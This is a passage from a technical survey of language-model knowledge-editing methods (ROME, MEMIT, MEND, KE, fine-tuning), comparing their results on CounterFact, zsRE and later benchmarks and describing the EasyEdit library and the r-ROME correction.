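- **Knowledge Neurons (KN)** uses gradients to find about ten neurons linked to the fact and changes their rows in the weight matrix.
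- **Knowledge Editor (KE)** trains a second network to predict a suitable weight change from the gradient.
- **MEND** also trains a second network, which converts the gradient for a new fact into a small update to several of the last layers.

The team wrote the two fine-tuning baselines and adapted the other three from outside code. Knowledge Neurons came from EleutherAI's reimplementation. Knowledge Editor (KE) and MEND came from the MEND repository, since the official KE code doesn't support GPT-2. KE and MEND need hours to days of training beforehand, but each edit then takes about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME.

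The table shows results on 7,500 CounterFact records, with one edit at a time. It compares ROME only with methods from 2022 or earlier.

| Method | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| FT | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 607.1 | 40.5 |
| FT+L | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 621.4 | 37.4 |
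| KN | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 570.4 | 30.3 |
| KE | 52.2 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 586.6 | 31.2 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 624.2 | 34.8 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 621.9 | 41.9 |

Edited models' scores are best compared with the unedited model's. Before editing, GPT-2 XL already preferred the false object in 22.2% of cases, and it preferred the right answer on only 78.1% of the neighbourhood prompts. ROME's 75.4% on those prompts is therefore a loss of 2.7 points.

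Plain fine-tuning inserted every fact but also spread it to other subjects, so the correct answer remained more likely than the new one on only 40.4% of neighbourhood prompts. Capping the weight changes protected the neighbouring subjects, but the edit then worked on fewer than half of the paraphrases. Knowledge Neurons barely changed the model's answers. KE and MEND usually succeeded on the requested prompt but had trouble with both paraphrases and neighbourhood prompts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, KE and MEND also caused the model to give medicine as the physicist Robert Millikan's field, while ROME did not.

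Training KE and MEND on CounterFact edits made the problem worse. Their paraphrase scores rose above 95, but their neighbourhood scores fell to 6.9 and 5.5. They had apparently learned to produce the new object almost regardless of the subject.

ROME's lead carried over to GPT-J, where it scored 91.5 overall on 2,000 records and the runner-up, constrained fine-tuning, scored 68.7.

### Ten thousand edits on GPT-J

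In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 CounterFact facts into the same model, leaving out records that contradicted each other. Their fine-tuning baseline here (FT-W) used weight decay instead of a hard cap, and they tuned it for 10,000 edits.

| Method | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency | Consistency | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
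| Unedited model | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 | – |
| FT-W | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 | 29 min |
| MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 31.1 | 98 s |
| ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 | 12.29 h |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 | 7.44 h |

MEMIT clearly performed best, but its neighbourhood score was almost ten points below the unedited model's. ROME did well up to 10 edits, but its performance was declining at 32 edits. MEND was already declining at 6 edits, and at 10,000 edits it left the model nearly unchanged.

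The overall score puts the other methods in a misleading order. ROME's three scores of about 50 come from a broken model, and its consistency of 3.3 suggests that the model was no longer writing about the subject. Yet its overall score is more than twice the unedited model's. ROME's fluency of 589.6 looks only slightly low, probably because varied nonsense has high entropy. Fine-tuning came second overall, although its fluency of 293.9 means its text was extremely repetitive. Anyone using summarize.py to compare methods should look at all the columns and include a row for the unedited model.

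ROME's result also says little about the corrected code, since 10,000 successive edits with the original code would almost certainly include a disabling one.

Scores also depend on the kind of fact. Meng and colleagues tested 27 relations separately, with 300 edits each, and every method struggled to change the sport an athlete plays, which is the example in the READMEs. When they mixed two relations in one batch of up to 700 facts, MEMIT scored close to the average of its results for each relation alone.

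"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" also tests MEMIT on true facts. Edits inserting the winners of the November 2022 US elections succeeded on all the requested prompts and 94% of the paraphrases. Editing in 289 facts about which constellation a star belongs to raised GPT-J's accuracy on them from 53% to 86%.

### How little a success requires

Suppose a model edited on a CounterFact example gives Rome a probability of 2%, Paris 1% and London 60%. The edit passes because Rome is more probable than Paris, even though the model would most likely answer "London". The rule is lenient because a prompt like "Percy Snow, the" has many acceptable continuations, so requiring "goaltender" to be the top prediction would fail good edits.

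The magnitudes show how much the lenient scoring matters. In Meng and colleagues' GPT-2 XL comparison, MEND passed 65.4% of paraphrase tests, but the new object led the old one by an average of only 12.2 points. ROME's pass rates were close, at 96.4% on paraphrases and 100.0% on the requested prompts, but its average leads were 62.7 and 97.9 points, so its edits were much weaker on rewordings than the pass rates suggest. On neighbourhood prompts, even unedited GPT-2 XL favours the right answer by an average of only 5.0 points, and ROME reduced this to 4.2.

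### zsRE and the tokens of an answer

zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is an older question-answering dataset that earlier work on editing had used, and the repositories include it for comparison. Its records ask for true facts. One asks the model to learn that the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service in 1958. Each record has a question, one paraphrase and one unrelated question. With no false object to compare against, the test is whether the model's most likely prediction is correct, which is stricter than CounterFact's rule.

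On 10,000 zsRE records, one edit at a time, GPT-2 XL gave these results:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Unrelated question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| FT | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
| FT+L | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 99.4 | 99.3 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

ROME is not the best method here, since the version of MEND trained on zsRE handles paraphrases better. The last column barely changes, and even plain fine-tuning, which badly damaged neighbouring subjects on CounterFact, loses only one point. This is because the unrelated question is chosen at random, while an edit mostly harms subjects that resemble the edited one. The column does drop when the model is badly damaged. After 10,000 ROME edits on GPT-J, Meng and colleagues saw it fall from 27.0 to 0.9. In that case zsRE shows the damage more clearly than CounterFact,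 where the same method still scored about 50.

Many answers are longer than one token, and the code gives the model the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each later one. The zsRE data loader does this explicitly for the unrelated question. One such question asks when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia, ended, and the expected answer is "16 August 1975". If the tokenizer splits that into three tokens, the loader makes three prompts. The first is the question alone, with "16" as the target. The second is the question followed by "16", with "August" as the target, and the third is the question followed by "16 August", with "1975" as the target.

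This practice, called teacher forcing, makes the test easier than real use, where the model continues from its own output and a wrong first token usually spoils everything after it. Under teacher forcing, a model that misses the first token can still get the rest right, sometimes without knowing the fact. For example, "States" is a safe guess after "United" in many contexts. The model also never has to decide where the answer ends. Teacher forcing has become one of the main objections of later critics of editing benchmarks.

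### What human readers noticed

Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to rank passages written by GPT-2 XL after a ROME edit, after constrained fine-tuning and with no edit. The volunteers made 150 evaluations covering 50 false facts. They preferred ROME to constrained fine-tuning by a factor of 1.8 for consistency with the new fact, but preferred constrained fine-tuning by a factor of about 1.3 for fluency. The automatic fluency measure did not show this difference, with scores of 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning.

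Readers can also rate an inaccurate passage highly. One edit changed Marián Hossa's sport from ice hockey to baseball, and all three raters ranked ROME's passage first for both consistency and fluency. The passage described a pitcher without a good fastball, which fit the edit, but it also called Hossa "the first African-American in the big leagues". The edit didn't call for that claim, and none of the repositories' scores would count it as an error.

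## Reuse in EasyEdit and later benchmarks

The original repositories support only GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so researchers who wanted to edit newer models had to adapt the code. The most extensive adaptation is EasyEdit, a library from the zjunlp group at Zhejiang University. It offers ROME, MEMIT and more than a dozen other methods through one interface.

### What EasyEdit copied and what it added

EasyEdit began in March 2023, and its first version came out that July. In *EasyEdit*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that practitioners lacked a standard implementation because each method came with its own code and test set-up. They thank the developers of the ROME library, and the maintainers acknowledge in EasyEdit's README that they use portions of its source code. The maintainers also credit *FastEdit* (hiyouga, 2023), a smaller tool for Llama-type models whose code "largely benefits"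 from the ROME implementation.

The EasyEdit folder for ROME keeps the original file names. The script compute_u.py finds the update direction from the averaged key, compute_v.py optimizes the new value, layer_stats.py collects the statistics for $C$, and rome_main.py assembles the edit. Before applying the weight decay, compute_v.py divides the size of the change by the squared size of the original vector. The weight decays of 0.5 in the code and 0.0015 in the ROME paper may therefore be on different scales, which would explain part of the conflict between ROME's published settings. The script doesn't rescale the KL penalty, so the conflict over that setting remains.

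Contributors add methods much as they did in the rome repository, with a settings class and a function named `apply_YourMethod_to_model`.

EasyEdit's main addition is `BaseEditor`, an object that replaces the separate editing notebook and evaluation script. The user loads a settings file, then supplies prompts, new answers and any test questions. One call returns the scores and the edited model. The option `sequential_edit` determines whether the next edit starts from the original weights or the edited ones. EasyEdit can undo a single edit within a sequence only for GRACE, a method that looks up replacement hidden states in a separate table.

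EasyEdit runs ROME and MEMIT on the GPT family, Llama, Baichuan, ChatGLM, InternLM, Qwen and Mistral. Its maintainers also publish memory figures, which the original repositories lack. With default settings, ROME needs 10 GB for GPT-2 XL, 27 GB for GPT-J and 31 GB for Llama 2 7B. MEMIT needs 11, 31 and 33 GB for the same models.

### EasyEdit's scores

EasyEdit's scores are not interchangeable with CounterFact's. Fluency is the same entropy measure in both, but EasyEdit's reliability score measures the accuracy of the model's predicted answer on the edited prompt, and its generalization score measures the same on rewordings. The corresponding CounterFact scores depend only on which of two objects the model considers more probable.

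Locality is the percentage of answer tokens that stay the same after the edit, whether or not the answer is correct. If two of three tokens are unchanged, the answer scores 66.67. A model that gives the same wrong location for the Louvre before and after the edit scores 100. On CounterFact, that answer would lower the scores of both the edited and unedited models.

Portability, which has no counterpart in CounterFact, covers questions one step of reasoning away from the edit, other names for the subject, and reversed relations such as marriage.

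Wang and colleagues used these measures to compare methods on Llama 2 7B with zsRE:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IKE | 100.00 | 99.98 | 69.19 | 67.56 |
| MEMIT | 92.94 | 85.97 | 99.49 | 60.64 |
| ROME | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 |
| MEND | 94.24 | 90.27 | 97.04 | 56.95 |
| FT-L | 56.94 | 52.02 | 96.32 | 51.03 |

FT-L is the constrained fine-tuning baseline from the ROME paper. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. It has the best portability as a result, but it also affects answers to unrelated questions. ROME and MEMIT work on Llama 2, though less reliably than on the GPT models, and their edits often fail to carry over to related questions.

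FT-L's poor result led Wang and colleagues to conclude that fine-tuning under such a constraint is not an effective way to edit knowledge. In March 2024 the maintainers added another version, FT-M, which trains one MLP layer on the answer alone and masks the rest of the text. They compared it with ROME on KnowEdit, their own collection of six reorganized datasets, again using Llama 2 7B. These are the results on two of the six:

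| Dataset | Measure | ROME | FT-L | FT-M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zsRE | Edit success | 96.77 | 53.93 | 99.98 |
| zsRE | Portability | 52.63 | 45.64 | 60.31 |
| zsRE | Locality | 53.67 | 73.42 | 89.78 |
| WikiData_counterfact | Edit success | 98.57 | 45.15 | 100.00 |
| WikiData_counterfact | Portability | 55.92 | 33.60 | 74.36 |
| WikiData_counterfact | Locality | 51.97 | 50.48 | 76.76 |

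FT-M beats ROME in every row. Part of ROME's lead over fine-tuning in 2022 may therefore have come from the choice of fine-tuning baseline. The comparison doesn't settle this, because it omits CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, where ordinary fine-tuning did most of its damage.

ROME's locality on zsRE is 99.63 in the first table and 53.67 in the second, with the same model. KnowEdit's locality questions are presumably harder, so a shared column heading doesn't make scores in EasyEdit's tables comparable. In November 2024, EasyEdit's maintainers fixed computational bugs in their ROME and MEMIT code and reported better results, so earlier papers that ran these methods through EasyEdit may understate their performance.

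EasyEdit was still active in 2026, but much of its recent work is on other ways to control a model. In April 2025 the group released a second framework, described in *EasyEdit2* (2025), for steering a model's behavior. It computes a vector from pairs of contrasting examples and adds it to the model's internal states as the model runs. One demonstration switches the output from English to Chinese, and others alter sentiment or personality. Steering doesn't change the weights and isn't a replacement for inserting individual facts. The older editing methods remain available.

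### How the correction spread

EasyEdit's copy of ROME included the key mismatch that caused the disabling edits. In spring 2024 Akshat Gupta, the correction's lead author, opened issue 233 to ask the maintainers to adopt r-ROME, the corrected implementation. They agreed but were busy with a conference deadline, so he submitted the code as pull request 237. A maintainer planned to reorganize and rename it, then postponed the work until after 22 May.

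r-ROME did eventually reach EasyEdit. By June 2026 the maintainers listed it as a separate method that supports the same model families as ROME. It isn't clear whether they merged pull request 237 or rewrote the code, and the project's news log has no entry for the change.

Because r-ROME is a separate option, a user who selects "ROME" probably still gets the mismatched formula, unless the November 2024 bug fixes removed it. The mismatch is most likely to ruin GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and rarely ruins Llama or Mistral models. r-ROME is therefore the safer choice for editing the two GPT models through EasyEdit, and a paper that reports EasyEdit results for "ROME" should specify which version it used.

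Meng's team does not appear to have corrected kmeng01/rome. In August 2026 its README had no warning about the fault and still described the repository as under active development. The corrected repository from Gupta and colleagues, a modified copy of kmeng01/rome, had 11 stars in an index entry, compared with hundreds for the original. Its settings files control which key the formula uses, and in sequential runs it tests the model on four standard language tasks after every 20 edits.

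### Ports to other models and tasks

Some projects changed what the methods edit. MEMIT_CSK, whose README is on the Ecosyste.ms page for *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, adapts MEMIT to correct GPT-2's common-sense judgments. These judgments may not depend on a named subject, so the code can apply edits at the subject, verb or object, and it uses its own procedure to choose layers.

MEMIT_CSK also uses different tests. One measures relapse, the share of previously correct judgments that an update makes wrong. Another uses related statements written by GPT-3, including some neighbours that should change with the edit and some that shouldn't. CounterFact only has neighbours that shouldn't change.

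Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested ROME on Mamba, a recurrent language model with no attention or MLP layers. Mamba therefore lacks the matrix that ROME usually edits. Each of its blocks has three projection matrices instead. One feeds the part that carries information between tokens, another feeds a gate, and the third produces the block's output. The team applied ROME to each matrix at every layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter model and scored the edits on the first 2,000 CounterFact records with the original metrics.

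Editing any of the three matrices gave high overall scores over a range of early to middle layers, but edits to the first matrix generalized poorly in the earliest layers, and edits to the other two got worse after about layer 43.

The team also traced 400 facts, swapping subjects ("Michael Jordan" for "Pelé") instead of adding noise, as Zhang and Nanda recommend. The middle layers at the last subject token stood out again. In transformers, MLP layers are important there and unimportant at the end of the prompt, but no single component of Mamba showed this pattern. Rank-one editing therefore works even where tracing doesn't identify one component as the store of facts, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that editing success is largely independent of tracing results.

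Other work builds on the formulas. On the MEMIT web page, Meng and colleagues describe Unified Concept Editing as an adaptation of ROME and MEMIT to image-generating diffusion models. EasyEdit includes EMMET, which extends ROME to batches of edits, and NAMET, which changes one line of MEMIT to add noise when extracting the target vectors. It also includes AlphaEdit, which projects each update so that the outputs for a set of protected facts don't change.

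### When the prompt mentions the edit

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test facts about related subjects, such as the Louvre, without mentioning the edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower. In real use, both can easily appear in the same text. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduces CounterFact+ to test this case by putting the edited statement before each of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. For example, one prompt becomes "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome. The Louvre is located in", and the correct answer is still Paris.

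This is the most direct reuse of the dataset among the later benchmarks. EasyEdit has the same kind of test, called "distracting". One of its examples is "Grant Hill is a professional soccer Magic Johnson is a professional", where the answer should be basketball. An unedited model might also repeat "soccer" after such an opening, so a fair test compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt.

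### Questions that combine facts

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether edited models can answer questions that chain two or more facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should answer that the river flowing through the tower's city is the Tiber. The benchmark uses its own questions rather than CounterFact's. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) describes a commonly used part of the benchmark as having 1,000 cases for each chain length of two, three and four facts. Another part has 1,868 cases based on real changes in the world, 1,421 of which need two facts. Each case has three wordings of its question.

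On the real-world changes, every method except fine-tuning scored almost perfectly with GPT-J on questions about individual facts, but accuracy on the chained questions fell well below the unedited model's. It fell further as the number of simultaneous edits grew, up to 3,000 in one part and 1,868 in the other.

Accuracy improved substantially when the model wrote out its reasoning. This suggests that the new fact is in the model but that the model has trouble using it without first stating it. To answer the river question directly, the model must retrieve "Rome" and then a fact about Rome before it writes anything. If it writes "Rome" first, the second step becomes an ordinary question about Rome.

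*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) covers a wider range of consequences with a benchmark called RippleEdits, which draws on Wikidata. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists its six criteria:

| Criterion | What should hold after an edit |
| --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow logically also change, such as the reverse of a sibling relation |
| Compositionality I | Questions that continue from the new object get the new answer |
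| Compositionality II | Questions that reach the edited subject through something else get the new answer |
| Subject aliasing | The edit holds when the prompt uses another name for the subject |
| Preservation | Other valid objects remain when a relation allows several |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the same subject stay as they were |

The editing methods often failed these tests, and models did worst on the two kinds of compositional question. A simple method that states the new fact in the prompt got the best results, which is consistent with IKE's portability score in EasyEdit.

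RippleEdits omits paraphrases of the edit and checks on other subjects because existing benchmarks cover them, so it supplements CounterFact rather than replacing it. It also tests one edit at a time, so it doesn't measure how well the consequences of each edit hold in a large MEMIT batch.

KnowEdit includes part of RippleEdits under the name WikiData_counterfact, which EasyEdit's maintainers warn is not the same dataset as CounterFact. The subjects in WikiData_counterfact come from the most viewed Wikipedia pages, because models often don't know facts about obscure subjects, and such facts are poor tests of whether an edit replaces existing knowledge.

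### Letting the model write its own answer

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) addresses teacher forcing, in which the model is given the correct earlier tokens of an answer. Its benchmark, QAEdit, draws its questions from mainstream question-answering tests instead of rearranging CounterFact or zsRE. The source tests have only questions and answers, so QAEdit adds the other fields that editing methods need. The experiment is close to what someone repairing a model would do. It takes questions that Llama 2 7B Chat gets wrong, edits in the correct answers, and tests the model again with lm-evaluation-harness, a standard evaluation tool.

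Edited models did worse on QAEdit than on the usual benchmarks. This could be because real questions are harder or because the usual scoring is too generous. To separate these explanations, *The Mirage of Model Editing* divides evaluation into four parts: the input, how the model generates its answer, where the output is cut off, and how the answer is scored. Researchers can then test the same edits under both kinds of evaluation.

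The difference can be large for long answers. A model that gets two of three tokens right when given the correct earlier tokens scores 67% on a token-by-token measure, but zero on a test that requires the whole answer. EasyEdit added this stricter evaluation in March 2025 but kept the older one, so two papers that use the same library and edits can report very different success rates.

### CounterFact and zsRE in recent work

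Researchers still use CounterFact, often alongside a newer benchmark. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests ROME on GPT-J with selected two-step questions from MQuAKE. The edited fact comes first in 240 of them and second in 359. The experiments vary the layer and the number of redundant edits, and score the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately. The paper uses MQuAKE to test whether the new knowledge is useful, and CounterFact to check for side effects with measures of specificity, fluency and consistency, which MQuAKE lacks.

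*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* uses MQuAKE as its only benchmark and compares its own method with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning on GPT-J, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. Continuing to use GPT-J, a model from 2021, makes new results easier to compare with the original ones, but results on GPT-J give little evidence of how the methods would perform on current models.

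zsRE survives mainly through EasyEdit, which distributes it together with CounterFact and includes a reorganized version with 1,301 test cases in KnowEdit. The original repositories are also still in use for teaching. The references for a 2025 machine-learning homework from NTU (2025), National Taiwan University, include both of them.

CounterFact's size is also becoming a limit, because it has only 21,919 records. UltraEdit, a method that the zjunlp group announced in June 2025, can make 20,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model in five minutes, and the group reports that it scales to millions. Testing millions of edits requires a different source of facts.
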